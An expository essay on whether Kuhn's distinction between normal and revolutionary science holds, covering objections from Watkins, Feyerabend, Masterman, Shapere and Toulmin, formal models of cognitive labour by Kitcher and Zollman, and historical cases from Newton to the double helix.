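Masterman's description of new fields is a better answer to Watkins. She argued that research in a new field starts from some trick, rough technique or picture and the insight that it applies there, and that the formal theory nearly always comes much later. If that is how paradigms begin, a new one need not be large and definite at first. However, her examples were new sciences, which have no established theory to overthrow.

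Watkins also assumed that the old theory was still working well. In Kuhn's account, however, scientists invent new theories during a crisis, when the old paradigm has lost much of its hold on them, so a promising hint may be enough to draw a scientist away from it. Watkins's argument is therefore much stronger against revolutions without a preceding crisis, and he needed to show that such revolutions occur.

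### When does an anomaly become intolerable?

Kuhn had said in London that scientists replaced each of the theories Popper cited only after it had ceased "adequately to support a puzzle-solving tradition". Watkins objected that this is a matter of degree. Since Kuhn held that every theory has unsolved puzzles, there must be some level at which anomalies become intolerable, and nobody knows what that level is. Historians can apply the criterion only after a change of paradigm, by inferring that the anomalies must have become intolerable, and used in this way it would fit any revolution.

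Watkins's example of a revolution without much pressure was Newton's replacement of Kepler. Astronomers knew of one puzzle, a disturbance in Saturn's orbit whenever the planet passed Jupiter, but Kuhn expects any healthy theory to have at least one unsolved puzzle. Newton does not seem to have thought that Kepler's system had failed, because he stated Kepler's first two laws uncorrected in the same proposition where he discussed Saturn. Edmond Halley even wrote in his review of the *Principia* that Newton had demonstrated the truth of Kepler's hypothesis. Watkins concluded that a dominant theory can give way simply because someone has freely developed a new theory that contradicts it.

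Kuhn answered that Watkins had looked for the crisis in the wrong field. Most astronomers already explained the planets' orbits by mechanical causes, so small departures from the ellipse required only a minor adjustment, and the change may not have been a revolution for them. Newton's revolution was in mechanics, which had been in a widely recognised crisis since the acceptance of Copernicus's system. This answer is reasonable for astronomy, although Kuhn admitted that he lacked the evidence to be certain. It is less convincing for mechanics, because a crisis that ran from the acceptance of Copernicus to Newton must have lasted for decades, and a state that long is hard to tell from a field's ordinary condition.

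Einstein's case is more awkward for Kuhn. Astronomers had known about Mercury's extra motion for half a century, but few took it as a reason to abandon Newton. Einstein started from a conflict between two theories. Kuhn partly accepted this kind of case. In London he had said that general relativity led scientists to test the accepted theory simply by existing, without a prior crisis. In his reply he agreed with Watkins that *Structure* had understated the role of puzzles within and between theories.

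Kuhn admitted the charge of vagueness but replied that Popper's position was just as vague. The idea that a theory must be testable in principle is fairly precise, and Kuhn relied on it too. But whether a particular failure refutes a theory in practice is a matter of judgement, and Popper had no more of a rule for deciding this than Kuhn had for recognising a crisis. Kuhn was right about this, so vagueness is no reason to prefer Popper, though Kuhn's own boundary remains just as vague.

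He also thought the vagueness useful because it lets scientists differ in how much anomaly they tolerate, a difference he had defended against Popper. Scientists need not fix their thresholds in advance, as long as they are sure they have one and know some of the discrepancies that would push them towards it. They may all value accuracy, simplicity and scope and still reach different decisions, because they differ in personality, education and earlier research, but they would all decide the same way if they shared an exact formula for choosing theories.

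This defence makes it harder to maintain that normal and revolutionary science occupy separate periods. Suppose the anomaly facing a theory could be measured on a single scale, and each scientist had a threshold above which it became intolerable. If everyone had the same threshold, the crisis would have a definite beginning. If thresholds differ, as Kuhn wants, the fraction of scientists who find the anomaly intolerable rises gradually as it grows, and for a time some scientists do normal science while others in the same field look for a replacement. The field may therefore change gradually even if each scientist switches suddenly, though it could still change abruptly if a few respected defectors led many others to follow.

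Kuhn's best example of an abrupt crisis came from quantum theory. From 1900 on, physicists increasingly recognised that Planck's quantum was inconsistent with the rest of physics. After 1911 they gradually gave up trying to remove the inconsistency and solved technical puzzles with the tools they had, with great success. For more than a decade, Einstein was the only physicist of note who kept looking for a consistent theory. Then, from 1922, physicists became convinced that existing methods would not solve the problems of the helium atom, the dispersion of light, and the anomalous Zeeman effect, an unexplained splitting of spectral lines in a magnetic field. Many began to try wilder versions of the theory. Barely three years later, matrix mechanics, the first form of the new quantum mechanics, ended the crisis.

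Publications and letters from the time document this crisis clearly, so Watkins was wrong to think one can identify a crisis only in retrospect. But Kuhn knew of no equally clear example in the history of science. He also used the word "crisis" for the trouble that Planck's work had caused before 1913, which most physicists had learned to live with.

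## Do loyalty to a theory and the invention of rivals go on at the same time?

In Kuhn's account of quantum theory, most physicists after 1911 solved puzzles with the tools they had, while Einstein kept looking for a consistent theory. Feyerabend (1970), in *Consolations for the Specialist*, argued that science is always divided like this, with some scientists staying loyal to an accepted theory while others invent rivals to it. If Feyerabend is right, Kuhn was wrong to place normal and revolutionary science in separate periods, although the two kinds of work could still be as different as Kuhn said.

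Feyerabend and Kuhn had argued about this at Berkeley in 1960 and 1961, when Feyerabend read drafts of *Structure* and sent Kuhn two letters that Gillies (2024) draws on in *Feyerabend’s Criticisms of Kuhn*. After the book came out, its influence worried Feyerabend. More than one social scientist told him that they now knew how to turn their field into a science by restricting criticism and reducing the number of general theories to one. Feyerabend asked whether Kuhn meant to describe science or to prescribe how to do it. Kuhn answered that he meant both, because scientists should keep their habits if those habits serve an essential function that nothing else would serve. But he thought that anyone who hoped to make a field mature by imposing agreement had badly misread him.

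Feyerabend also complained that Kuhn's description of puzzle-solving fits organised crime. When a safebreaker fails, his colleagues blame him, not the theory of electromagnetism. Kuhn replied that he saw no problem if his description fitted bank robbery as well. Feyerabend's serious point was that Kuhn had not said what scientists gain from solving puzzles, whereas criminals do it for money. The best answer he could find in Kuhn was that normal science leads to revolutions by exposing where a theory fails. Feyerabend doubted that science changes in this way.

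### Why facts alone cannot remove a theory

Feyerabend asked whether it is reasonable to keep a theory despite evidence against it and, if so, how a scientist could ever reasonably give it up. Tenacity was his name for the advice to choose the theory that promises the most fruitful results and stay with it despite considerable difficulties.

He thought the advice was sound, partly because a later version of a theory may explain what the original could not. Experiments can also mislead. D. C. Miller repeated the Michelson–Morley experiment and seemed to detect the earth's motion through the ether, and physicists needed about twenty-five years to account for his result.

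Feyerabend's main reason was that scientists hardly ever compare a theory directly with the facts. To test Copernicus's astronomy, they also needed assumptions about the atmosphere, about how bodies behave on a moving earth, and about how people see through telescopes. Feyerabend called the subjects that supply these assumptions auxiliary sciences, and he thought it extremely unlikely that they would all improve at the moment someone proposed a new cosmology. For example, a stone dropped from a tower lands at its foot. Until physicists had a new theory of motion, this seemed to show that the earth stands still. Because basic theories and auxiliary sciences are often "out of phase", a clash with plain facts may show only that a theory does not yet fit the rest of science.

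But if scientists may keep a theory in the face of any fact, facts alone cannot remove it. Feyerabend's solution was to bring in rival theories. A rival can make the accepted theory's difficulties more conspicuous and also offer a possible way to solve them. Once the rival is the more promising of the two, scientists who follow the principle of tenacity have reason to switch to it. Scientists who want to be able to replace their theories must therefore invent and develop alternatives, a practice Feyerabend called proliferation.

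On this argument, rivals give scientists a reason to abandon a theory, but they do not determine when keeping it becomes unreasonable, since the old theory might recover if its supporters waited a little longer. Feyerabend raised this objection against Lakatos later in the same paper. He argued that without a time limit, a standard that lets theories develop never rules anything out, and that whatever the limit, one can ask why scientists should not wait longer. The objection applies equally to his own principle of tenacity.

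Kuhn had already accepted much of the argument. He had written that scientists cannot refute a theory without an alternative, and that Copernicus's proposal deepened the crisis in the astronomy it came from. Feyerabend concluded that Kuhn had the order wrong. If rivals help turn ordinary anomalies into a crisis, some scientists must be developing them before the crisis begins. And since every theory always has anomalies, he saw no reason to wait before looking for alternatives.

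Logically, a rival only has to be present before the old theory falls, so one that appeared late in a long and peaceful normal period would be enough. Feyerabend needed historical evidence to show that rivals are always present.

### Three frameworks in nineteenth-century physics

Feyerabend claimed that at least three incompatible paradigms existed in the second third of the nineteenth century. One was mechanics, which scientists applied to astronomy, gases and even medicine. Another was the phenomenological theory of heat, which describes heat, work and temperature without reference to what matter is made of. The third was the electrodynamics of Faraday and Maxwell, from which Heinrich Hertz later removed the mechanical models. Feyerabend argued that the interaction between these frameworks brought down classical physics.

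Special relativity came from the conflict between Maxwell's theory and Newton's mechanics. Maxwell's equations give the speed of light in empty space as:

c = 1/√(ε₀μ₀)

Here ε₀ and μ₀ are constants that describe electric and magnetic effects, and the formula contains no term for an observer's motion. In Newton's mechanics, however, someone who moves towards a light source at speed v should find the light arriving at c + v. Physicists could avoid a contradiction by supposing that c is the speed relative to an ether that fills space, but they failed to detect the earth's motion through it. In 1905 Einstein kept Maxwell's equations and changed the mechanics. Feyerabend notes that Henri Poincaré had pointed out this conflict in 1899 and again in 1904.

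Brownian motion is a better example of how a rival theory can turn a familiar fact into a refutation. In the 1820s the botanist Robert Brown reported that small particles in a liquid jiggle without stopping. This conflicts with the strict second law of thermodynamics, by which heat from a liquid at a single temperature cannot keep producing motion by itself. But nobody could measure the heat that one particle exchanged with the liquid, so physicists needed the kinetic theory, which treats heat as the motion of molecules, to show that the jiggling refuted the law. Einstein used the theory in 1905 to calculate how far a particle should drift in a given time, and Jean Perrin's measurements soon confirmed the result. A scientist who used only thermodynamics, without the kinetic theory, could have watched the particles for eighty years without learning that the law has exceptions.

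Research on the radiation from hot bodies combined mechanics, thermodynamics and the wave theory of light. Planck had long thought that the second law held without exception, and he distrusted Boltzmann's view that it was only statistical. In 1900 he nevertheless borrowed Boltzmann's method of counting and divided energy into units of size:

E = hν

Here ν is the frequency of the radiation and h is Planck's constant. Feyerabend thought such research would have collapsed if every physicist had kept to a single framework.

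Kuhn accepted this history and gave the same answer he had given Popper on the theory of matter, that different specialties chose different tools and each could still practise normal science. This explains how the frameworks coexisted but not how they came to overthrow one another, which required someone to work on more than one of them. Kuhn could reply that removing conflicts between theories is itself a task for normal science, as he now emphasised. But then Einstein's starting point in 1905 was an ordinary puzzle for Kuhn and a piece of philosophical criticism for Feyerabend, and the work itself does not show which description is correct.

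Feyerabend's three frameworks existed side by side in the middle of the nineteenth century, but most of the conflicts he describes became acute only near its end. For decades many physicists built mechanical models of Maxwell's field and saw no contradiction with Newton. That resembles a long normal period followed by a crisis. The theory of heat supports Feyerabend better. By 1876 Josef Loschmidt had objected that the laws of mechanics work equally well backwards in time, so they cannot by themselves explain why heat flows only from hot to cold. Physicists were arguing about the foundations of heat a generation before quantum theory, while many of their colleagues kept using thermodynamics as before.

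### Why revolutions still look like separate events

Feyerabend credited Lakatos with the idea that tenacity and proliferation are always present together. Lakatos applied it to research programmes, series of theories that share a protected core while scientists adjust the assumptions around it. Feyerabend saw no need to distinguish programmes from theories. He proposed to speak of normal and philosophical components of science instead of Kuhn's normal periods and revolutions.

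Feyerabend described the components as "two very different traditions", one exploring what a theory can do without regard to alternatives and the other criticising it from outside. He therefore kept Kuhn's difference in kind between the two activities and rejected only their separation in time. He also used the division to explain why people trained for normal science are so good at replacing theories, which Kuhn had found odd. In Feyerabend's view, the people who make revolutions mostly belong to the philosophical component. They know the normal practice but can also think outside it, as Einstein could.

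He then had to explain why revolutions appear only now and then. He answered that the normal component is large and well entrenched, so everyone notices when it changes. Its members resist most strongly when a change seems close, and their resistance draws public attention to critics who had been at work all along. Young scientists take up the new ideas, and journalists publicise the most startling of them. The majority may finally convert for poor reasons, such as the death of an influential opponent who left no school. On this account, scientists are already questioning foundations before a revolution, and the revolution itself is a change of "interest and of publicity".

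The explanation is plausible, but in Kuhn's quantum case the number of people doing philosophical work also rose sharply after 1922, not just the publicity it received. Feyerabend could answer that a component's size matters less than what it does, since a single person can revolutionise an epoch. That answer preserves his claim that both components are always present but makes it much weaker, because one dissenter in a field of hundreds is enough to make it true.

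### Has the time for proliferation passed?

Kuhn gave Feyerabend the same answer he gave Popper. He argued that once scientists have a mature theory, the time for steady criticism and the invention of rivals has passed, because they will learn more by exploiting the theory they have. He called this his only genuine disagreement with Popper about normal science.

David Bohm's work on quantum theory became a test case. Feyerabend remembered Kuhn criticising Bohm for disturbing the uniformity of the field, and asked why Einstein should have been free to do what Bohm was not. Kuhn protested that he had objected only to Bohm's strategy of attacking the paradoxes without a technical puzzle. Bohm's 1952 theory later helped lead the physicist John Bell to an inequality, published in 1964, that experimenters could test. Feyerabend could say that an unpopular rival had proved useful while the accepted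 theory was thriving, though Kuhn could reply that it did so only when Bell tied it to something measurable.

Kuhn welcomed differences in scientists' judgement because he wanted a community to keep more than one option open. He asked, "How else could the group as a whole hedge its bets?"

In a footnote he mentioned another way to get the same result, which was to calculate the probability of each theory and assign a corresponding fraction of the profession to it. He meant this as a *reductio ad absurdum*, but twenty years later a philosopher took the idea seriously and worked out the mathematics.

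### How should a community divide its work?

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines a day in 1787 when the evidence at first favours the phlogiston theory over Lavoisier's chemistry by 0.51 to 0.49. At noon, Lavoisier performs an experiment that reverses the figures, and every rational chemist changes sides. Each chemist has followed the evidence, but the community has put all its effort into one theory even though the two are almost equally likely.

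Kitcher's simplest model concerns methods rather than theories. Chemists want the structure of an important molecule, and they can use X-ray crystallography or build models by guesswork. Suppose that n of N chemists use crystallography and the rest build models. Kitcher lets the chance that method i succeeds with n workers be:

pᵢ(n) = pᵢ(1 − e⁻ᵏⁿ)

The constant pᵢ is the best chance the method could have with unlimited workers, and k measures how quickly extra workers help. Kitcher assumes that at most one method can succeed, so the community's chance is the sum of the two. It is highest when:

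n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k

For 20 chemists, with p₁ = 0.6 for crystallography, p₂ = 0.3 for model-building and k = 0.5, the formula gives n ≈ 10.7. So 11 chemists should use crystallography and 9 should build models, although everyone agrees that crystallography is twice as promising.

| How the chemists decide | Crystallography | Models | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each picks the better method | 20 | 0 | 60.0% |
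| Each tries to win a prize | 14 | 6 | 88.5% |
| A planner maximises the group's chance | 11 | 9 | 89.4% |

The middle row comes from Kitcher's suggestion that ambition can lead scientists to divide their work much as a planner would. Suppose that whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be the winner. With 14 chemists on crystallography, each has about a 4.3 per cent chance of the prize. A chemist who left to build models would have about a 4.2 per cent chance, so nobody leaves. The six model-builders each have about a 4.8 per cent chance and would also lower it by switching. Selfish chemists therefore come close to the best division without intending to, while chemists who care only about using the better method do much worse.

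This good result depends on how quickly a small group can make progress. Kitcher also considers methods that need a critical mass of workers. A chemist who leaves a popular method for one of these alone achieves almost nothing, so everyone may stay where they are even though the community would gain if several moved. Kitcher suggests that the head of a laboratory can solve this problem by moving a whole team at once. In such a field, change would come in jumps even if the evidence shifted gradually.

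For theories, Kitcher supposes that one of two rivals is true, with probabilities q₁ and q₂. If everyone works on the true theory, the community gains u₁, and if everyone works on the false one, it loses the same amount. If it divides its effort and one theory wins the contest, it gains a smaller amount u₂. Let p be the chance that a true theory overcomes its anomalies when enough people work on it. Dividing is then better when:

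pu₂ > (q₁ − q₂)u₁

If p is 0.5 and u₂ is 80 per cent of u₁, the community should divide whenever the two probabilities differ by less than 0.4. For example, it should divide if the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, but unite behind one theory if they are 0.8 and 0.2. So Kuhn's advice to concentrate on one theory is right under some conditions, and Feyerabend's advice to support rivals is right under others.

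Kitcher's historical examples show how hard it is to tell which conditions hold. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have proved that no force could move the continents, yet Alexander du Toit and a few others went on developing Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, which geologists later accepted in a new form. Priestley defended phlogiston with similar persistence, but chemists never took the theory up again. Kitcher thinks both communities benefited from having such people, though nobody at the time could have known which of the two men was giving a good theory the chance it needed.

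### How long should disagreement last?

The scientists in Kitcher's model know the probabilities, whereas real scientists have to learn them from experiments and from one another. *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (Zollman, 2007) uses computer simulations to study how much of one another's evidence scientists should see.

In a hypothetical case, doctors can prescribe an old drug that works half the time or a new one that works 50.1 per cent of the time. They do not know whether the new drug is slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients the drug they think is better, sees some colleagues' results, and revises their belief by the rules of probability. If all the doctors come to favour the old drug, nobody tests the new one any more, so the mistake becomes permanent.

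Doctors can easily abandon the new drug even when it is better. A doctor who is 51 per cent confident in it and sees it work for 490 of 1,000 patients drops to 49 per cent and stops using it. About a quarter of rounds would go at least that badly by chance. If all the doctors share their results, they may all abandon the drug after a few unlucky rounds. Zollman found that groups in which each doctor hears from only two neighbours take longer to agree but more often agree on the better drug.

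All these doctors follow the same rule throughout, yet the group moves from a period of disagreement to one of consensus. Two such periods in a field's history therefore do not show that its scientists did two different kinds of work.

Stubbornness can also protect a good option. Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, found that a community can preserve disagreement either by limiting information or by starting with members who hold extreme beliefs. If it does both, the disagreement never ends, so the scientists fail to converge on the truth. He concluded that a community needs diversity that lasts for a while and then disappears. This partly supports Feyerabend's defence of tenacity but counts against his wish for scientists to keep developing rivals indefinitely.

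The advice to communicate less holds only in narrow circumstances. Rosenstock, O’Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, repeated the simulations with different parameters. For six researchers, the sparse network's advantage shrank to about two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51 per cent of the time, and effectively vanished at 53 per cent. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group reached the right answer in 99.12 per cent of runs and took 20 rounds on average. The sparse group was always right but needed 1,977 rounds. Rosenstock and colleagues add that a real community can seldom know beforehand how hard its problem is, and therefore whether less communication would help. They recommend collecting more data instead.

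They do accept that some temporary disagreement helps, because this result holds under many changes to the models. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* extends the point to teams in general. But *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023) emphasises that whatever keeps alternatives alive can also delay agreement on a theory that deserves it.

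Zollman's doctors have both drugs from the start, just as Kitcher's chemists have both methods. Kuhn and Feyerabend disagreed mainly about an earlier stage, when a theory is doing well and no serious rival exists. A model would have to include the resources used in searching for a rival, and the chance of finding none, to settle whether anyone should try to invent one at that stage.

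## Is the word "paradigm" precise enough to mark a boundary?

Since Kuhn defined a revolution as a change of paradigm, the line between normal and revolutionary science can be no clearer than the word "paradigm". Two historians who use the word differently could agree on every fact about an episode and still disagree about whether it was a revolution. Scientists themselves may be less sure whether they are still working in an old framework or already in a new one than Zollman's doctors are about which of two drugs they are prescribing, which the doctors always know.

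### Masterman's twenty-one senses

Margaret Masterman made the most thorough complaint about the word "paradigm". She considered Kuhn one of the outstanding philosophers of science of the time, and thought the existence of normal science "crashingly obvious" to anyone who did research. But after making a subject index of *Structure*, she reported that Kuhn used "paradigm" in at least twenty-one senses, which she sorted into three groups in *The Nature of a Paradigm*, her paper in the volume that Lakatos and Musgrave edited.

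In the first group, a paradigm is a world-view, a set of beliefs that shapes how people see a large part of reality. Kuhn wrote, for example, of a philosophical paradigm that Descartes started. In the second, it is a social achievement, meaning work that a community recognises and the research habits that grow from it. Kuhn compared this to a judicial decision in common law, which later courts accept and develop in new cases. In the third, it is an artefact, a concrete thing that a scientist can use, such as a textbook, an instrument or an analogy.

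One of Kuhn's artefacts is an eighteenth-century test for the "goodness" of air. A chemist mixed two volumes of a gas with one of nitric oxide, shook the mixture over water and measured what was left. Ordinary air left one volume, and chemists expected any other gas to leave more. When Priestley and Lavoisier tried the test on oxygen, about one volume remained, so both took the gas for a kind of air. Much later, and partly by accident, Priestley used four times as much nitric oxide and found that almost nothing remained. By relying on the standard test, both men had assumed that no gas could behave as oxygen does.

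Masterman's count of the senses of "paradigm" is generous, since it includes political institutions, which Kuhn had only said are weakened by crisis as paradigms are, and a trick pack of cards from a psychology experiment that he had used as an illustration. Kuhn, who gave her total as twenty-two, attributed most of the differences to inconsistent style, such as calling Newton's laws a paradigm in one place and part of a paradigm in another. But better editing would not have merged her three groups of senses, and a change of world-view is much larger than a change of instrument.

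### Why Masterman put the artefact first

Masterman thought Kuhn's critics saw a paradigm as a world-view because they did not take normal science seriously. If normal science consists of solving puzzles, a paradigm must be something scientists can use to solve them. A chemist can work out what to do next from a technique or an instrument, but not from the mere belief that matter consists of atoms.

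She also found the social sense circular. In that sense, a paradigm is an achievement that a community already recognises, but the people who start a new field must be following something before they have achieved anything.

Masterman thought a new field starts with a trick, in which scientists use a picture of one thing to represent another. A chemist can use a model made of wire and beads, which resembles a child's toy, to represent a protein. Biologists who speak of the genetic code borrow a picture of language, with its letters, words and punctuation, and apply it to biochemistry. Like a metaphor in a poem, such a picture fails if people stretch it too far. Masterman thought theories collapse partly for this reason, even when nobody has discovered an awkward new fact.

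This suggests a fairly clear boundary: scientists do normal science while they extend an analogy, and they make a revolution when they replace it. But Masterman's account of how they extend an analogy makes the boundary less clear. She thought that they do it by resemblance more than by rules, and she compared the process to a computer program that looks for inexact matches. Each item gets a 1 for every feature it has and a 0 for every feature it lacks. Suppose two items count as alike if they agree on at least four features out of five:

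- 11111 and 11110 are alike, because they agree on four.
- 11110 and 11100 are alike, because they agree on four.
- 11111 and 11100 are not alike, because they agree on only three.

Masterman noted that if A resembles B and B resembles C, A need not resemble C, though she did not apply the point to revolutions. If she was right about how paradigms grow, scientists could extend a paradigm in small steps, each version close to the last, and end with something unlike the original without any single step being the revolution. She also admitted that one can tell a new line of research from a whole new science only in hindsight.

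### Shapere's objection

In a 1964 review of *Structure*, the philosopher Dudley Shapere objected that "paradigm" covers so much that Kuhn's main thesis becomes nearly empty. If a paradigm includes every law, method, standard and instrument that scientists share, then saying that a paradigm governs their research means little more than that they have something in common, which nobody would deny and no historical evidence could refute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* gives the review as an example of the book's hostile reception among philosophers.

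Shapere also objected that Kuhn gave no way to distinguish a new paradigm from a new version of the old one. In 1788, for example, Joseph-Louis Lagrange published a form of mechanics that let physicists solve many problems without working out every force, which Newton's method required. Where both methods apply, they give the same predictions, so Lagrange seems to have produced a new version of Newton's theory. But he changed how physicists set up a problem, which could make his method a new paradigm in Masterman's artefact sense.

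Kuhn called Shapere's and Masterman's criticisms particularly cogent. Shapere asked how a change in a word's meaning differs from a change in how people apply it. Kuhn answered, in a footnote to his reply in Lakatos and Musgrave, that there was no difference as the theory of meaning then stood. That makes it harder for him to answer Chang's point that terms often change meaning when scientists merely revise a theory.

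The charge that "paradigm" is empty is strongest against the word's broadest sense and weakest against the sense Masterman preferred, which refers to the particular tools and solved problems that scientists depend on. The claim that scientists depend on these could be false, since they might instead learn a theory first and work out its applications by rule. Kuhn addressed the problem by separating the broad sense from the narrow one.

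### The disciplinary matrix and the exemplar

In his 1969 postscript, Kuhn renamed the broad sense of "paradigm" the disciplinary matrix. It is the whole set of commitments that explains why members of a specialty communicate easily and mostly agree in their professional judgements. He described four parts of it but did not claim that the list was complete.

Symbolic generalisations are statements, such as f = ma, that the group accepts without question and can express formally. Models range from convictions about what exists, such as that heat is the motion of particles, to useful comparisons, such as treating gas molecules as tiny billiard balls. Values include accuracy, simplicity and consistency. Scientists can share these values but apply them differently, as Einstein and Bohr did in judging the old quantum theory.

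The fourth part consists of exemplars, the concrete solved problems from which students learn. Kuhn wanted to keep the word "paradigm" for these, since they had first led him to it, but he admitted to "having lost control of the word".

He thought exemplars were the most original and least understood part of his book. Students often report that they understood a chapter perfectly but could not solve the problems at the end. Kuhn's explanation was that a law such as f = ma is only a sketch, which takes a different form in each situation. For a body in free fall, which covers a distance s in time t, it becomes:

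mg = m d²s/dt²

For a pendulum of length l at an angle θ from the vertical, it becomes:

mg sin θ = −ml d²θ/dt²

Students learn to write the right version of a law for a new problem by seeing that the problem resembles one they have already solved. Kuhn argued that they are then learning something about nature, not just practising what they know.

Researchers use exemplars in the same way. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb to its original height on another, and he saw that a pendulum behaves similarly. Christiaan Huygens then treated a solid pendulum as a collection of Galileo's simple ones. Daniel Bernoulli extended the comparison to water running out of a tank. When a little water escapes through a hole at depth h, the effect on the centre of gravity is the same as if that water had dropped from the surface to the hole. If it leaves at speed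 v, it could rise to a height of v²/2g. In a wide tank, where the rest of the water barely moves, the two heights must be equal:

h = v²/2g, so v = √(2gh)

Galileo, Huygens and Daniel Bernoulli all relied on one principle, "Actual descent equals potential ascent". It implies, for example, that water leaves a hole one metre below the surface at about 4.4 metres per second. Kuhn pointed out that the words of the principle would mean almost nothing to someone who had never seen the problems these men used it to solve.

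The idea of exemplars answers the charge that "paradigm" is an empty term, but it makes the boundary between normal and revolutionary science harder to draw. Kuhn held that scientists recognise resemblances to exemplars without a full set of rules, and he advised against looking for such a set. If he was right, nobody can list everything a framework contains and check new work against the list.

Kuhn also gave up the idea that a field matures when it acquires its first paradigm. Masterman had observed that psychology and the social and information sciences had too many paradigms, each supporting normal science in a narrow area. Kuhn agreed that even the rival schools of an immature field have paradigms. A mature field differs in having a paradigm that identifies challenging puzzles and gives able scientists confidence that they can solve them. So a shared paradigm is no longer enough to show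 that researchers are doing normal science.

### Did a paradigm change in 1953?

In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick proposed that DNA consists of two strands wound into a double helix. Each strand carries a sequence of chemical bases, which pair across the strands, adenine with thymine and guanine with cytosine. Either strand therefore determines the other, which suggested how cells copy their genes. Watson and Crick found the structure by building a metal model that had to agree with the known sizes of the chemical groups and with X-ray evidence, much of it from Rosalind Franklin.

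If a paradigm is a world-view, the discovery of the double helix hardly changed it. Most biochemists already believed that heredity depends on molecules that obey ordinary chemistry, and the discovery confirmed this. The physicist turned biologist Max Delbrück had hoped that the study of genes would reveal a paradox and lead to new laws of physics, but the double helix presented no such paradox.

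If a paradigm is a social achievement, it changed over the decade after 1953, as biologists built their research habits around the structure of DNA. In 1958 Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl showed that bacteria copy DNA as the 1953 model had suggested, and from 1961 biochemists worked out which sequences of bases stand for which components of proteins.

If a paradigm is an artefact, Watson and Crick created a new one when they finished their model of DNA. Anyone who understood the model could now pose definite puzzles, such as how the strands separate or how the order of the bases specifies a protein. But Linus Pauling had used model building to find a helix in proteins two years earlier, so a crystallographer could reasonably say that Watson and Crick had solved a hard puzzle with an existing tool.

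So the answer is no, yes but later, or yes at once, depending on the sense. Kuhn's disciplinary matrix replaces these three verdicts with a separate one for each part:

| Part of the matrix | Before the double helix | Afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic generalisations | DNA contains about as much adenine as thymine, and as much guanine as cytosine | The same ratios, with base pairing as the explanation | Kept and explained |
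| Models | A gene is a unit of unknown structure, perhaps a protein | A gene is a stretch of paired bases | Partly replaced |
| Values | Accuracy, simplicity, consistency | The same | None |
| Exemplars | Pauling's protein helix, among others | The same, and the double helix | One added |

If "paradigm" means only an exemplar, the field gained a new paradigm in 1953 without losing an old one. That looks more like growth than revolution, since in Kuhn's revolutions a new paradigm replaces an old one. If "paradigm" means the disciplinary matrix, one of its four parts changed in a way that displaced earlier beliefs, and Kuhn did not say whether a change in one part is enough for a revolution.

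### How much of the matrix must change?

Kuhn described a revolution as a special sort of change involving "a certain sort of reconstruction of group commitments", but he did not define that sort of reconstruction. His closest approach to a test concerns symbolic generalisations, some of which are partly laws and partly definitions. Ohm's law relates the current I in a circuit to the voltage V and the resistance R:

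I = V/R

To accept it, physicists had to redefine both current and resistance, and many of them fought it. The Joule–Lenz law gives the heat H that a current produces each second:

H = RI²

It met no such resistance, because physicists already knew what all three quantities were and simply learned something new about them. Kuhn suspected that in every revolution scientists abandon some generalisation that had been true partly by definition.

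This test would be useful, but it dates the change in genetics differently. Geneticists had long treated the gene as a single unit that performs one function, mutates as a whole and never breaks when chromosomes exchange parts. This description was partly a definition of "gene". From 1955 Seymour Benzer showed, in a virus that infects bacteria, that chromosomes can exchange parts within a gene and that a gene contains many sites that can mutate separately. By Kuhn's test, Benzer's work has a better claim to be revolutionary than the double helix, although the double helix made his results much easier to understand. The test is also a matter of degree, since Kuhn held that the balance between law and definition in such a statement shifts over time.

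Kuhn could reply that a distinction may be sound even if its edge is vague, and that the parts of a matrix "form a whole and function together". If the parts usually changed together, mixed cases such as DNA would be rare and the missing rule would seldom matter. But he gave no evidence that they do. His own account of chemistry counts against it, since nineteenth-century chemists shared Dalton's rules of combination while they disagreed about atoms. He also said that how much a group must agree on depends on what the group does. The amount that must change for a revolution presumably varies too, so no fixed share of the matrix could serve as the boundary.

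The repair therefore removes much of the ambiguity in "paradigm" but does not define the boundary between normal and revolutionary science. Kuhn might have relied on examples instead of a rule, as he thought scientists do. In a footnote to the postscript, he explained that people can tell swans from geese at sight because there are no birds in between, and that they would need a specific criterion if there were a continuous range. He did not ask whether there is a similar gap between normal and revolutionary changes, and he made one harder to find by insisting that a revolution may be small and affect fewer than twenty-five people.

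## Does science change by gradual variation and selection?

In *Does the Distinction between Normal and Revolutionary Science Hold Water?* (1970), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin argued that once Kuhn admitted that no revolution is total, only a difference of degree remained between normal and revolutionary changes. Toulmin wanted to replace Kuhn's theory with one modelled on Darwin's, in which scientists propose many variants of current ideas and keep a few.

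Toulmin studied mathematics and physics before Ludwig Wittgenstein influenced him at Cambridge. According to Dresow's *Toulmania '53* (2024), Toulmin had already written in 1953 that physicists treat departures from an accepted law as anomalies that need explaining. This resembles Kuhn's view, but Toulmin did not suggest that accumulating anomalies lead to major changes in science.

### From catastrophes to small changes

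Toulmin based his argument on the history of geology between 1825 and 1860. The French naturalist Georges Cuvier had found sharp breaks in the rock and fossil record, which he attributed to catastrophes unlike anything now happening on earth. His opponents, the uniformitarians, held that the same kinds of causes had always acted in the same ways.

In Toulmin's account, the uniformitarians and catastrophists gradually moved towards each other. Darwin found on the coast of Chile that recent earthquakes had shifted layers of rock by as much as 20 feet in a single tremor. This convinced Charles Lyell, a leading uniformitarian, that past earthquakes might have been more severe than he had supposed. Meanwhile Louis Agassiz, who developed Cuvier's theory at Harvard, had to assume more and more catastrophes, and smaller ones, to fit the evidence. Eventually there were so many that they showed regularities,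 and geologists could no longer claim that they were beyond natural explanation. Since the catastrophists had defined a catastrophe as a change that ordinary causes could not explain, they could no longer tell catastrophes from ordinary change.

Toulmin thought Kuhn was making the same mistake. In 1962, as Toulmin read him, Kuhn described revolutions as breaks so complete that supporters of the old and new theories could not understand each other. By 1965 Kuhn seemed to be discussing smaller conceptual changes that happen often. Toulmin suspected that every generation of scientists with its own ideas is at cross-purposes with the previous one on some points. If no break is complete, there are no revolutions in Kuhn's original sense.

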